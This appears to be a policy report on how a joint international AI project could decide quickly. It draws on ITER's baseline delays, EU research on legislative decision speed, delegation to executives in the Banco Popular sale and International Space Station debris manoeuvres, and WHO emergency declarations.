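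ITER's baseline is the project's approved plan for scope, schedule and cost. The previous baseline, from 2016, scheduled the reactor to start up in 2025. Pietro Barabaschi began work on a more realistic timetable when he became director general in 2022, and the council received it about two years later, according to NucNet.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that ITER's science and technology committee reviewed the new plan before the management committee and the council did. The staff then presented it at the council's meeting of June 19–20, 2024. The plan rearranged the assembly of the reactor, added tests, and scheduled the first fusion operation, with deuterium fuel, for 2035. The council sent the plan for further evaluation, including an evaluation of its higher cost, according to ITER (2024).

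Five months later, the council endorsed the plan's "overall approach" and asked the staff to reduce its risks and costs further. ITER (2024) reports that the council based this on the analyses that members had "carried out so far", so governments had evidently not finished their work. If the council had also met in September, it would probably have had less analysis to go on and might have deferred the question to November.

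In the meantime, the project used the new plan. The council supported it in 2024 as a working plan for daily management and measuring progress, according to ITER, and approved a 2025 budget that conformed to it. In November 2025 the council reviewed the project's performance against the new schedule and costs. In June 2026 it expressed appreciation for work "under Baseline 2024" (ITER, 2026), but did not announce that it had formally approved the plan. By then, two years and four more council meetings had passed since the council first received the plan.

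Work could continue partly because the council must be unanimous to approve the project's total budget but not an annual one. Members could therefore fund the next year's work before agreeing on the cost of the whole project. This saved time, but each year of spending under a provisional plan made it harder for a member to reject the plan later.

A plan may need further approval even after the council formally approves it. In June 2016 the council approved the schedule that preceded the current one, but the members, and in some countries the budget authorities, still had to approve it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For a joint AI project, more frequent council meetings would let delegates vote on a new plan sooner, but they would not speed up a finance ministry's review of its cost or a parliament's vote on the money. A project could save more time by sending governments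 its estimates while staff were still drafting the plan, so that governments could begin their own analyses before the council received the final text.

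## What research finds about decision speed in the EU and international organizations

The councils of CERN and ITER met regularly but still took years over decisions that their member governments were not ready to make. Political scientists have also studied delays in decision-making across thousands of EU laws. They broadly agree that proposals pass faster when governments can outvote one another, and more slowly when the European Parliament has a say or governments want very different things. They disagree about whether a body slows down as it gains members.

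### Measuring how long a decision takes

The EU studies measure the time from when the Commission formally proposes a law to when the Council adopts it. This excludes two parts of decision latency, the drafting of the proposal and everything after adoption. For the law on EuroHPC's AI factories, this measure would cover 145 of the 300 days between the announcement and entry into force.

Researchers also have to choose which proposals to include when they average decision times. Golub (1999), in *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, separates forward lag, the average for proposals made in a given year, from backward lag, the average for proposals adopted in that year. If a council adopts many ten-year-old proposals in one year, its backward lag for that year rises sharply, even though the council has become more decisive.

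If a researcher drops pending proposals, the Council looks faster than it was, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. Golub collected 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995 for directives, EU laws that set a goal and leave the method to member states. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were still pending.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, solves this problem. A proposal that has been pending for 900 days is what statisticians call a censored case, meaning that its final duration is unknown but must be longer than 900 days. The method uses this information without guessing the end date.

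The central quantity is the hazard rate, the rate at which the Council adopts proposals of a given age that are still pending:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here S(t) is the share of proposals still pending after t days, and f(t) is the share that the Council adopts per day at that age. If 200 proposals have been pending for 60 days and the Council adopts two of them the next day, the hazard rate at 60 days is 1% a day.

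A hazard ratio is one group's hazard rate divided by another's. In an invented example, the hazard rate is 0.5% a day under unanimity and the hazard ratio for majority voting is 2, so the rate under majority voting is 1% a day. If both rates stay constant as a proposal ages, the expected duration is one divided by the rate, which is 200 days under unanimity and 100 days under majority voting.

A hazard ratio of 2 halves the duration only if the hazard rate is constant. In another common model, the rate changes with age t in proportion to t^(p − 1), and a hazard ratio of r divides the duration by r^(1/p). With a hazard ratio of 2, the 200 days become 50 if p is 0.5 (the rate falls with age) and about 141 if p is 2 (the rate rises with age).

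Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, found that for most kinds of law, the rate at which the EU adopts pending proposals peaks about 45 days after the proposal and then falls toward zero. Part of the fall may occur because the Council passes the easy proposals first, leaving the difficult ones. Schulz and König used a log-logistic model because it allows the rate to rise and then fall, and Golub did the same. The model's coefficients convert directly into durations. In Golub's model, for example, a coefficient of −1.36 multiplies the duration by e^(−1.36), or about 0.26.

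### Majority voting and the European Parliament

The EU's founding treaty allowed majority voting in many areas, but most scholars once believed that governments hardly used it before 1987. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, an informal agreement that France had insisted on, governments were said to avoid outvoting one another on vital interests. Golub and Ovádek (2024) describe in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* how leaders informally renounced the compromise at a summit in Paris in 1974.

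Golub tested the common belief on 1,141 directives, excluding those the Commission had withdrawn. From 1974 to 1979, proposals that legally needed only a qualified majority took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. The formal rule should have made no difference if governments had ignored it. The rule could have this effect even without actual votes, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise early.

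Majority voting's speed advantage shrank for proposals made after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979, when it reduced decision time by only 13%. Golub attributes this to her confrontational style and her campaign to cut Britain's budget contribution. But his model identifies her effect only by the date of each proposal, so it can't separate that effect from anything else that changed in 1979. After the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, majority decisions slowed again, by 91%. Golub suspects that governments had gone back to seeking consensus even where they could vote.

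Giving the European Parliament more power slowed decisions. Treaty reforms introduced the cooperation procedure in 1987, which gave Parliament a second reading of many laws, and codecision in 1993, which gave it a veto over some. Golub estimates that cooperation made decisions take 147% longer and codecision 174% longer.

Schulz and König examined 5,183 proposals made between 1984 and 1994 for all kinds of binding law. The median proposal took 156 days. Of the proposals the Council had decided by the end of 1995, 14.5% had taken a year or more. One, on exemptions from value-added tax, had taken 3,626 days.

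In Schulz and König's model, majority voting cut decision time by 79% compared with unanimity, close to Golub's figure for the 1970s. A formal role for Parliament increased decision time by 286%. For a regulation outside the EU's main policy areas, their coefficients for 1984 imply a median of about 1,130 days under unanimity and 234 under majority voting. A formal role for Parliament would raise the 234 days to about 904, cancelling most of the time saved by majority voting. Schulz and König argue that governments accepted the delay because they wanted EU laws to have more democratic legitimacy.

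Schulz and König explain the effect of voting rules with a simple model. Seven governments are ordered from the one that wants the least regulation to the one that wants the most. If all seven must agree, they cannot change an existing law that lies between the positions of the first and the seventh, because any change would leave at least one of them worse off. If five votes are enough, they are unable to change the law only when it lies between the positions of the third and the fifth.

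In practice, governments can escape such a deadlock by offering concessions on other matters, but bargaining takes time. Schulz and König therefore assume that decisions take longer when the range of laws the members cannot change is wider. Their results fit this assumption, but they do not derive it from a model of bargaining.

### Differences in what governments want

The row of governments also suggests that decisions should slow down when governments move further apart. To test this, König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, used the election manifestos of governing parties to measure what each government wanted. For each policy area, he calculated the distance between the two most extreme governments and compared it with how long 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1999 took.

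Greater distance was associated with slower decisions in agriculture, trade and the internal market, but not in a fourth area, common rules. König also looked for signs that governments grow more alike as they work together, as some scholars expect, but found none.

He again found that majority voting speeds up decisions and that Parliament slows them down. If his coefficients are read in line with that conclusion, they imply that majority voting cut decision time by a little over half and Parliament added only about 16%. His model leaves out the year of the proposal and the type of law, both of which Schulz and König included, so the two estimates of Parliament's effect are hard to compare.

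Party manifestos are a rough guide to negotiating positions. König's measure for the internal market, for example, counts favourable mentions of personal freedom, local autonomy and free enterprise. A party could mention all three often without having a view on a product safety directive. König also had no comparable data on the positions of the Commission and Parliament.

### The number of members

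Golub's 1999 study found that decisions did not slow down when Greece joined in 1981 or when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, even though a larger council has more governments to consult and more possible objections. He suggests that new members may add fewer disagreements than their number alone would suggest, because countries must show before they join that they can accept existing EU law.

Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, used a different model and data on 1,669 directives from 1968 to 1998, and concluded that enlargement had made decisions faster. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, analyzed all directives, regulations and decisions proposed from 1976 to 2006 and found that enlargement had made decisions slower. They argue that each additional member makes a decision harder to organize. Their data include the first years after ten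 countries joined in 2004, while Golub's end when the EU had 15 members.

Hertz and Leuffen's result is more relevant to a large council because it covers a larger membership and a broader range of laws, but it is not conclusive. Brutschin notes in *How Group Size Affects the Dynamics of EU Decision-Making* that studies of enlargement contradict one another and that the conditions under which size matters remain unclear. A new member with extreme views could slow a council more than several members who agree with the majority.

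### Why the studies disagreed

An early study by Sloot and Verschuren of proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986 found that the voting rule made no difference to decision speed. Schulz and König suggest that this may be because the study used ordinary regression, which cannot properly handle proposals that are still pending.

The studies also used different samples. Golub chose directives, which made up less than a fifth of EU laws in Schulz and König's period, because he considered them the most important and contentious. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, disputes this using the Council's agendas, which separate items that ministers discuss from those they approve as a block. By this measure, directives were more contentious than regulations between 1987 and 1993, when ministers discussed 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, but not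 between 1995 and 1999, when they discussed 10% and 17%.

Official records are also incomplete. The EU database that König used is complete only from 1984, so studies of earlier decades had to use printed documents. *EUPROPS* presents Golub's newer dataset, which covers 1958 to 2021.

Some proposals stayed pending so long that a new treaty changed the rules for adopting them, so a directive that needed unanimity in 1986 might need only a majority in 1988. In 1999, Golub accounted for this by splitting his data at each treaty change and treating proposals still pending on that date as undecided.

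Researchers took longest to account for effects that change over a proposal's life. In Schulz and König's data, proposals under majority voting had a much higher hazard rate than those under unanimity for the first 300 days, and about the same rate afterward. A single hazard ratio averages the two periods, so a sample with many routine laws that pass quickly can produce a different estimate from one with many old disputes, even if the underlying pattern is the same.

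In his 2007 study, Golub used a Cox model, which makes no assumption about how the hazard rate changes with age. The basic model does assume that the ratio between two groups' hazard rates stays constant, so he added terms that let the effects change over time. König objected that Golub had not shown that these terms solved the problem.

Golub and Bernard Steunenberg then reanalysed the same data, comparing the delay from the cooperation procedure with the time saved by majority voting. According to König's summary, the delay was the stronger effect for the first eight months of a proposal's life, the two cancelled out for the next eight, and majority voting was stronger after 16 months. Golub and Steunenberg also found that Thatcher's government had sped up some decisions, where Golub had originally found a slowdown.

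| Study | Sample | Model | Majority voting | Parliament's role | More members | Greater differences in preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (1999) | 1,141 directives, 1974–95 | Log-logistic | 74% shorter in 1974–79, 13% after that | 147% to 174% longer | No effect | Measured only indirectly |
| Schulz and König (2000) | 5,183 proposals, 1984–94 | Log-logistic | 79% shorter | 286% longer | – | Measured only indirectly |
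| König (2007) | 9,131 proposals, 1984–99 | Log-logistic | About 53% shorter | About 16% longer | – | Longer in three policy areas |
| Golub (2007) | 1,669 directives, 1968–98 | Cox | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Longer when extreme |
| Hertz and Leuffen (2011) | All directives, regulations and decisions, 1976–2006 | Cox | – | – | Longer | – |

The first two effects have had the same direction across samples and models, although their sizes vary widely. The effect of differences in preferences has good support, but the measures are crude.

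### Crises and agendas in international organizations

EU laws rarely have to pass within days, so research on how organizations respond to violent conflict is more relevant to an AI project's urgent decisions. In *Time to React* (2014), the political scientist Heidi Hardt compared how quickly four regional organizations responded to crises: the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. She interviewed their ambassadors and concluded that informal ties among them help explain the differences in speed. Ambassadors who know and trust one another can learn early what each government will accept and settle much of a decision before the formal meeting.

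Interviews can show how such ties work, but they are weaker evidence of how much time the ties save, because ambassadors have reason to value their own relationships. Hardt's finding is compatible with König's, since delegates who know each other well may reach agreement faster even if their governments' aims remain just as far apart.

A council cannot decide a matter until it is on the agenda. Binder and Golub (2020) used survival analysis to study how long civil conflicts take to reach the agenda of the UN Security Council. Some reach it within days, others take years, and some never do. Binder and Golub found that the timing depends not only on the interests of the five permanent members, but also on the harm to civilians and neighbouring countries, the interests of the ten elected members, and disagreements within each group.

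Their study covers delays that the EU research misses, because they measure time from the start of the conflict rather than from a formal proposal. For a joint AI project, the equivalent delay would be between a dangerous test result and its appearance on the council's agenda. If members disagree about whether the result is serious, they may lose more time during this period than in the vote.

Magnus Lundgren, Theresa Squatrito and Jonas Tallberg (2018) found that policy in international organizations stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly by a large amount, a pattern known as punctuated equilibrium. The usual explanation is that decision makers can attend to only a few problems at once and need strong pressure before they change course. Such an organization may decide at a reasonable average speed and still neglect a growing risk for years. The EU budget revision that followed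 the invasion of Ukraine is a similar case.

### What applies to a joint AI project

The case for majority voting does not depend on anything specific to the EU, so it probably applies to a joint AI project too. Forethought's nine founders could be ordered by policy preference, like the seven governments in Schulz and König's model. If all nine had to agree, they could not change any policy that lay between the first and the ninth. If any six were enough, they would be unable to change only those policies between the fourth and the sixth.

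However, the United States could block any major decision, because these would also need two thirds of the vote share and it would hold 52%. If it stood at one end of the row, the founders could not change a policy that lay between its position and that of the sixth founder, counting from the American end. This assumes that later members would supply any other votes needed. The two-thirds rule would therefore save the most time on subjects where the American position was near the middle.

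The findings on Parliament suggest that members of a joint AI project should count every body whose consent they need. The project would probably have no parliament of its own, but national parliaments might have to approve some decisions. The EU estimates cannot show how much time this would add, because the European Parliament amends laws as well as approving them.

The evidence gives founders more reason to choose members based on what each government wants than to aim for a particular number. If they admit countries with very different aims, they could allow urgent matters to be decided without the full council.

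The hazard rate falls after about 45 days, so a paper that a council has not decided on within a few weeks may wait a long time. As another precaution, the project could set a date on which an undecided paper goes automatically to ministers. Deadlines seem to affect timing in the EU. Proposals in which Parliament had a formal role tended to pass at one of two ages, and Schulz and König think this may reflect the time limits on second readings.

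The percentages themselves do not apply to a joint AI project, because more than two thirds of the proposals Schulz and König studied concerned agriculture and trade, and many made small changes to existing rules. Majority voting applied to about four fifths of the proposals, so the median of 156 days already reflects the time it saves. A joint AI project that voted by majority but otherwise worked like the EU would usually have needed far longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's finding about Astra and the model's release.

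All of the EU studies also leave out laws that were never proposed. The Commission may not propose a law that it expects a government to veto, so the slowest decisions under unanimity may be missing from the data. If the rule changes to majority voting, the Commission may start to propose more controversial laws, which take longer. Both effects would make majority voting look less useful than it is.

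In an AI project, the proposals that are never made could be the most important ones. An engineer who expects the council to refuse may never ask for a pause in a training run, and the records would show no delay. The project could reduce this problem by recording the date of every serious warning, including those that never become proposals, and measuring decision time from that date.

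## Delegating urgent decisions to executives and technical bodies

Even a council that votes by majority needs days or weeks to decide, so the members of a joint AI project would have to delegate some urgent decisions. Governments have done this in other fields. In June 2017 an EU agency arranged the sale of a failing Spanish bank in about a day, and flight controllers in Houston and Moscow can move the International Space Station with less than six hours' warning. ITER's members gave its director general more authority in 2015, but the reactor fell further behind schedule.

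### Why states delegate and what they fear

Political scientists study such arrangements with principal-agent theory, in which a principal grants authority to an agent, who uses it on the principal's behalf. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake et al., 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. In a joint AI project, the member states would be the principals and the executive director would be their agent.

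An executive or technical body with delegated authority can act while national delegates are still waiting for instructions, and it can hire specialists who know more than the delegates. States also delegate to make their promises more credible. Hawkins and colleagues note that some states have even let an international organization penalize them in order to settle disputes or strengthen a treaty.

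States fear slack, meaning unwanted independent action by the agent. It takes two main forms. Shirking is doing too little work, as when a director fails to investigate a security warning. Slippage is moving policy toward the agent's own preferences, as when a director who wants an early release interprets a doubtful safety test favorably.

Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion, the freedom that principals give an agent to choose how to reach a goal, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains after the principals set up their controls. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. Members of an AI project could likewise let a security chief choose how to respond to an intrusion while still supervising the chief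 closely.

Delegation is worthwhile if the time it saves is worth more than the agent's expected mistakes and the cost of supervision:

c × d > m + p × L

Here c is the cost of a day's delay, d the number of days saved, m the cost of supervision, p the chance of a decision the members would not have wanted, and L the loss from such a decision. The formula assumes the council would have decided correctly.

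In an invented example, each day of delay costs $2 million, and delegating a decision to an executive saves 30 days, or $60 million. Supervising the executive costs $5 million, and there is a 10% chance of a bad decision that costs $200 million. The expected cost of delegating is $25 million, so the members should delegate. If a bad decision would cost $1 billion, the expected cost rises to $105 million and they should not. Adding a two-day veto period that catches four out of five bad decisions would reduce the savings to $56 million and the expected cost to $25 million, making delegation worthwhile again.

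Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences differ more, or when voting rules do not match the distribution of power. In the formula's terms, members with very different aims will disagree about what counts as a bad decision, and each will expect more bad decisions.

### Controls on an executive

| Control | What the members do | Delay to an urgent decision | Main weakness |
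|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Define beforehand what the executive may decide | None | An unforeseen case may fall outside it |
| Spending ceiling | Set a maximum per purchase or per year | None below the ceiling | Prices may outgrow it |
| Reporting | Read reports and commission audits | None | Members learn of mistakes afterward |
| Veto period | Object before the decision takes effect | The length of the period | Members may have too little time to study the decision |
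| Later ratification | Confirm or cancel a decision already in effect | None | It cannot undo an irreversible act |
| Dismissal | Replace the executive | None | The harm is done, and finding a successor takes time |

The right mix of controls depends on whether the members could reverse the decision. Later ratification suits a pause in training, because the council can order the staff to resume. It would be useless after an irreversible step such as releasing model weights. A spending ceiling for chips would need regular increases, because the cost of a leading cluster is rising fast.

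### The sale of Banco Popular

The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that handles failing large banks in the euro area. It can close, restructure or sell a failing bank, which is called resolution. According to CaixaBank Research, EU law sets three conditions for resolution: the bank is failing or likely to fail, no private solution or action by its supervisor would prevent the failure, and resolution is in the public interest.

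Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, was running out of cash in early June 2017. The authorities then acted in this order:

1. On June 6, the European Central Bank, which supervised Popular, determined that it was failing or likely to fail. Popular would soon have been unable to pay its debts, according to the European Central Bank's *ECB determined Banco Popular Español S.A. was failing or likely to fail* (2017). The central bank notified the Board.
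2. The Board judged that the other two conditions also held. It chose a sale, which is one of four resolution tools in EU law, as Agence Europe's *Commission approves plan to resolve Spanish bank Banco Popular by sale* notes.
3. On June 7, the Board adopted a decision transferring all of Popular's shares and capital instruments, as Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus (2017), in *The resolution of Banco Popular*, report. The buyer was Banco Santander, which paid one euro.
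4. The European Commission endorsed the decision the same day.
5. Spain's resolution authority, FROB (2017), carried out the sale.

The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that Popular would continue to operate normally as part of Santander with immediate effect. Santander planned to raise €7 billion to cover Popular's capital shortfall, according to Central Banking's *ECB approves resolution of Spanish bank*.

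The 2014 regulation that created the Board gives the Commission and the Council only 24 hours to veto a plan. Within that time, the Commission must endorse the plan or object to the parts where the Board had discretion. During the first 12 hours, it can also ask the Council to reject the plan as contrary to the public interest. The Council decides by simple majority and only if the Commission asks it to, so a single government cannot hold up the sale of a bank.

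The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246 of 7 June 2017 endorsing the resolution scheme* (2017) is brief and mainly records the Commission's agreement with the Board's reasons. The endorsement may still be more than a formality, because the Commission has an observer at the Board's meetings and its officials can follow a case before the 24 hours begin.

The Board had also begun preparing well before June 6, drawing up a resolution plan for Popular in 2016. In the days before the bank failed, it ordered a valuation and had FROB approach possible buyers. The decision took about a day because staff had already done much of the work that would otherwise have followed the central bank's finding.

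Investors who lost their money sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the first test cases in June 2022, almost five years after the sale. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that investors could not challenge the Board's plan separately, because only the Commission's endorsement gave it legal effect. The Commission therefore had to defend in court a decision it had approved within a day. Members of a joint AI project who held a similar veto might want to use all the time available.

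Delegation was easier in this case partly because a private buyer supplied the money. If nobody had wanted the bank, the Board would have had to use another tool and perhaps draw on the banks' common rescue fund, over which the Council has more say.

### Who decides on the International Space Station

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and European members of ESA run the Space Station together. Their governments signed a general agreement, and NASA then concluded a separate memorandum with each partner agency. NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) sets different rules for three kinds of decision:

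- **Operations:** A board with one representative from each partner agency tries to reach consensus. If it cannot do so in the time required, the NASA chair may decide. A partner that disputes the decision need not carry it out on its own part of the station while consultations continue.
- **Political matters:** The chair has no power to decide. If the board cannot agree, the partners can only consult one another and use the agreement's procedures for settling disputes.
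- **Emergencies in orbit:** Staff follow contingency procedures that the partners have drawn up. If no procedure fits, the partners consult. If there is no time for this, or they cannot agree in time, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and crew, again following procedures agreed in advance.

During a mission, the flight director in charge of Mission Control in Houston makes the real-time decisions, while NASA's managers oversee the programme, according to a presentation by Van Cise, a flight director. Other control centres share voice channels with Houston, and a NASA training presentation calls the Houston flight director the "unambiguous final authority". In orbit, the commander of the International Space Station enforces safety procedures on behalf of all the partners, under the crew's code of conduct in the Code of Federal Regulations.

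### Moving the station away from debris

Collisions with old satellites and rocket parts are a regular danger to the station. The US military checks the station's path against its catalogue of debris every eight hours, as NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018) describes. If an object may pass close by, a flight controller in Houston calculates the probability of a collision. The flight rules then say what to do:

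| Probability of collision | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | No action |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Move the station unless this would seriously disrupt operations |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Move it unless the manoeuvre would put the crew at greater risk, or could prevent a crew or cargo ship from docking |
| Above 1 in 100 | Move it, except in the last minutes of a docking |

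NASA could have set a stricter lower limit, such as one in a million, but it explains that the station might then have to move every week, which would interrupt research and use up fuel. The rules therefore reflect a judgment about acceptable risk that officials made before any particular piece of debris approached.

The estimates can change quickly. In one case that NASA describes, the probability of a collision was below 1 in a trillion with 37 hours left before the closest approach. It had passed the first limit with 29 hours left, and was about 1 in 900 with 21 hours left. It dropped again, then reached about 1 in 77 with less than 10 hours left.

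An ordinary avoidance manoeuvre takes about 24 hours to plan and test. Bois, who led ESA's mission team, recounts that in 2012 controllers received a warning only six hours before a close approach, and that the partners responded by creating a predetermined manoeuvre. Its commands are already stored in the station's computers, with four choices of engine burn. Controllers can carry it out with as little as five and a half hours left. Before it existed, the crew could only shelter in their Soyuz capsules, ready to leave.

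In October 2014, ESA's cargo ship *Georges Lemaître* performed this manoeuvre for the first time. A fragment of the Russian satellite Kosmos 2251 would cross the station's orbit at 20:13 Greenwich Mean Time. Bois gives the times of the burn and the crossing. The other times in the table come from applying NASA's standard schedule to that burn, so the actual times may have differed slightly.

| Time (GMT) | Step |
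|---|---|
| 15:02 | Houston begins to power down equipment |
| 15:17 | Houston fixes the solar panels in a safe position |
| 16:12 | The flight directors in Houston and Moscow authorize the manoeuvre |
| 16:22 | Houston hands control of the station's orientation to the Russian segment |
| 16:42 | Moscow starts the automatic sequence |
| 17:42 | The cargo ship's engines raise the station's speed by 0.5 metres per second |
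| 20:13 | The debris crosses the station's original path |

Controllers had also checked that the new path would not bring the station too close to other debris.

The 16:12 step shows a limit on Houston's authority. The station's thrusters are on the Russian side, and Moscow operates them, so both flight directors approve a burn. Similarly, if one member hosted a data centre for a joint AI project, the executive could have full authority under the treaty and still need the host country's staff to carry out an order. Members could test this arrangement by having the host's engineers practise a shutdown.

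Clear authority did not prevent mistakes at first. Howorth, of NASA's flight dynamics group, reports that an avoidance manoeuvre failed in 1999 after all the parties involved made errors. Houston and Moscow then clarified their procedures. By December 2022 the International Space Station had moved to avoid debris 32 times, according to Space.com's *International Space Station fires thrusters to dodge hunk of space debris*. The arrangement also kept working when the American and Russian governments were on very poor terms. NASA and the Russian space agency coordinated another predetermined manoeuvre in November 2024.

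### ITER's reforms of 2015

ITER's problem was slow management of a long construction project. Its central organization designs the reactor, but seven domestic agencies, one for each member, buy most of the parts. A design change could raise an agency's costs, so the director general often had to negotiate changes that the head of an ordinary construction project would order.

Even urgent reviews could take months at ITER. In November 2012 the ITER council asked its management advisory committee for a special meeting on critical components and the schedule. The committee met in March 2013, according to *Benchmarking ITER progress* by Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency for ITER. The consultancy Ernst & Young called Fusion for Energy's own decision-making "cumbersome" and "ill-adapted", according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report*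 (2013).

William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led an outside assessment of ITER in 2013. His team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The team recommended replacing the director general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by half or more. It also called for less bureaucracy and a realistic schedule, according to a summary by Fusion Power Associates, an American fusion advocacy group. GAO found that the unreliable schedule was one reason the US Department of Energy could not set a firm baseline for its own costs.

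The council received the assessment on November 21, 2013 (ITER, 2013). In December Motojima asked the council for "more authority and flexibility" (Motojima, 2013). The council unanimously approved reforms at an extraordinary session on February 13, 2014, 84 days after receiving the assessment (ITER, 2014). In March 2015 it appointed a new director general, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed his action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Dismissing an executive is a slow means of control when seven governments have to agree on a successor, and in this case the appointment came almost 16 months after the assessment.

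In *Pull together for fusion*, Bigot describes authority as central to the plan he had submitted before his formal appointment. Managers from the central organization and the seven agencies began to meet at least monthly in a new Executive Project Board, where they could settle disputes without waiting for the council. Joint teams of 20 to 50 people handled technical questions. The members also created a reserve fund, which the director general could use to pay for design changes that an agency would otherwise have had to finance.

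Decisions became easier in some ways, but the results are mixed. In June 2016 the ITER council approved a new schedule up to the start of operation in 2025, and in November it approved the rest, up to full fusion power in 2035. The 2024 plan moved full operation to 2039, and management put the extra cost at about €5 billion. The COVID-19 pandemic and defects in large components caused part of this delay. The later delays do not show that the reforms failed, because nobody can observe how ITER would have done without them.

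The members also kept much of their control after the reforms. The domestic agencies remained separate legal entities, and the council still had to approve the overall schedule and budget. A joint AI project would face the same difficulty if members contributed chips and data centres through national agencies instead of paying into a common budget.

### When delegation works

The three cases differ in how much the members had settled before they needed a decision.

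| | Banco Popular | Station debris | ITER after 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Failing banks | Safety of the station and crew | Construction of the whole reactor |
| Criteria for acting | Three legal conditions | Numerical limits on risk | Mostly the judgment of managers |
| Prepared options | Four tools, a plan and a search for buyers | Four stored engine burns | Few |
| Resources | A private buyer's money | Fuel already in orbit | A reserve fund for design changes |
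| Time to act | About a day | Hours | Monthly meetings for shared decisions |

Three cases cannot show which row matters most, and building a reactor is harder than firing an engine. But the missing items suggest where an executive would have to stop and ask. Without criteria, the flight director would have to ask managers how much risk they accept. Without prepared options, controllers would need 24 hours to design a burn, and without fuel they could not use their authority.

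Agreed criteria would be the hardest to obtain for AI. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will cause a disaster in the way that controllers can estimate the probability of a collision from radar data and the laws of motion. The members would therefore have to define the executive's powers by observable events, such as a confirmed theft of weights or a failed safety test. Staff might still dispute whether a test had failed, so the mandate should name who decides.

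### Decisions that may be too political

Governments may object that decisions about deploying or securing advanced AI are too political to delegate. A release could shift military or economic power among the members. The Space Station's partners shared this concern, so they let the NASA chair settle technical disputes but not political matters.

Governments delegated decisions in the other cases even though the stakes were high. Debris threatens the lives of the crew, and the sale of Popular cost investors their money. But the governments had agreed to keep the crew alive and to prevent a bank run before they chose an agent in each case. Members of an AI project probably agree that thieves should not get the weights, but they may disagree about whether to offer a powerful model to foreign companies. Even well-designed controls would not resolve that disagreement.

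One reply is that states can delegate the power to stop work while keeping the power to let it proceed. An executive could then halt a training run or withdraw a model within the hour, and the council would decide later whether to resume. Stopping a run without good reason would lose the project time and money, but the members could correct that mistake, whereas they could not undo a mistaken release of weights. Governments have given individuals comparable powers elsewhere. For example, the World Health Organization's Director-General can declare an emergency.

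Suspending a model can still be a political decision. Anthropic cut off all users when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and a similar suspension by a joint project might cut off hospitals and ministries that use its model. If resuming counted as a major decision under Forethought's proposal, the United States alone or any four of the nine founders could block it. A minority could therefore press the executive for a brief halt and then make it permanent by blocking the restart.

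The members could prevent this by letting a halt expire after, say, 14 days unless the council extended it, but a dangerous run might then resume because the council had failed to agree. The members could also set different defaults for different cases. A halt after a confirmed security breach would continue until independent experts had verified the repairs, while a halt to a public service would expire.

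Some emergencies would also require more than the power to stop. The Space Station has to fire its engines to avoid debris. After a break-in, an AI project might need to change its encryption keys, cut off a member's access or move its work to another data centre. The members could approve a list of such actions in advance, as the station's partners did with the four engine burns, and have the staff rehearse them. Cutting off a member would be the hardest to agree on, because every government would have to accept that the executive might use the power against it.

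## How quickly the World Health Organization declares emergencies

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without a vote of the member states. Two directors-general declared nine such emergencies between April 2009 and November 2026. Some declarations came within two weeks of the first notice to WHO, but one took almost a year. Governments had already delegated the decision in every case, so the record shows where a joint AI project could still lose time after governments delegate its decisions.

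### From notification to recommendations

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties that WHO's members rewrote in 2005 and amended in 2024. It defines a PHEIC by three criteria: the event is extraordinary, it endangers other states through the international spread of disease, and it potentially requires a coordinated international response. A declaration normally involves these steps:

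1. **Notification:** National officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of their assessment, as *Global Public Health Security* explains. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough.
2. **Verification:** WHO can also pick up reports from other sources and ask the state about them. The state must give a first reply within 24 hours.
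3. **Consultation:** If the Director-General thinks the event is a PHEIC, he consults the affected state. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he asks an emergency committee whether the event qualifies. The state has no veto.
4. **Advice:** The committee consists of outside experts whom the Director-General selects. It advises on the emergency and on what countries should do about it.
5. **Decision:** The Director-General decides, taking into account the committee's advice, the evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic.
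6. **Temporary recommendations:** WHO advises countries on measures such as testing, isolation and travel. The advice is not binding and expires after three months unless the Director-General renews it.

Renewing an emergency declaration can become routine. Polio has been a public health emergency of international concern since 2014, and its emergency committee held its 45th meeting on May 14, 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

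An emergency committee can meet quickly. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* records that the first one met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Prompt notification is less dependable, because the 24-hour deadline for countries to notify the organization starts only after officials have assessed the event, and a clinic may overlook the first patients for weeks.

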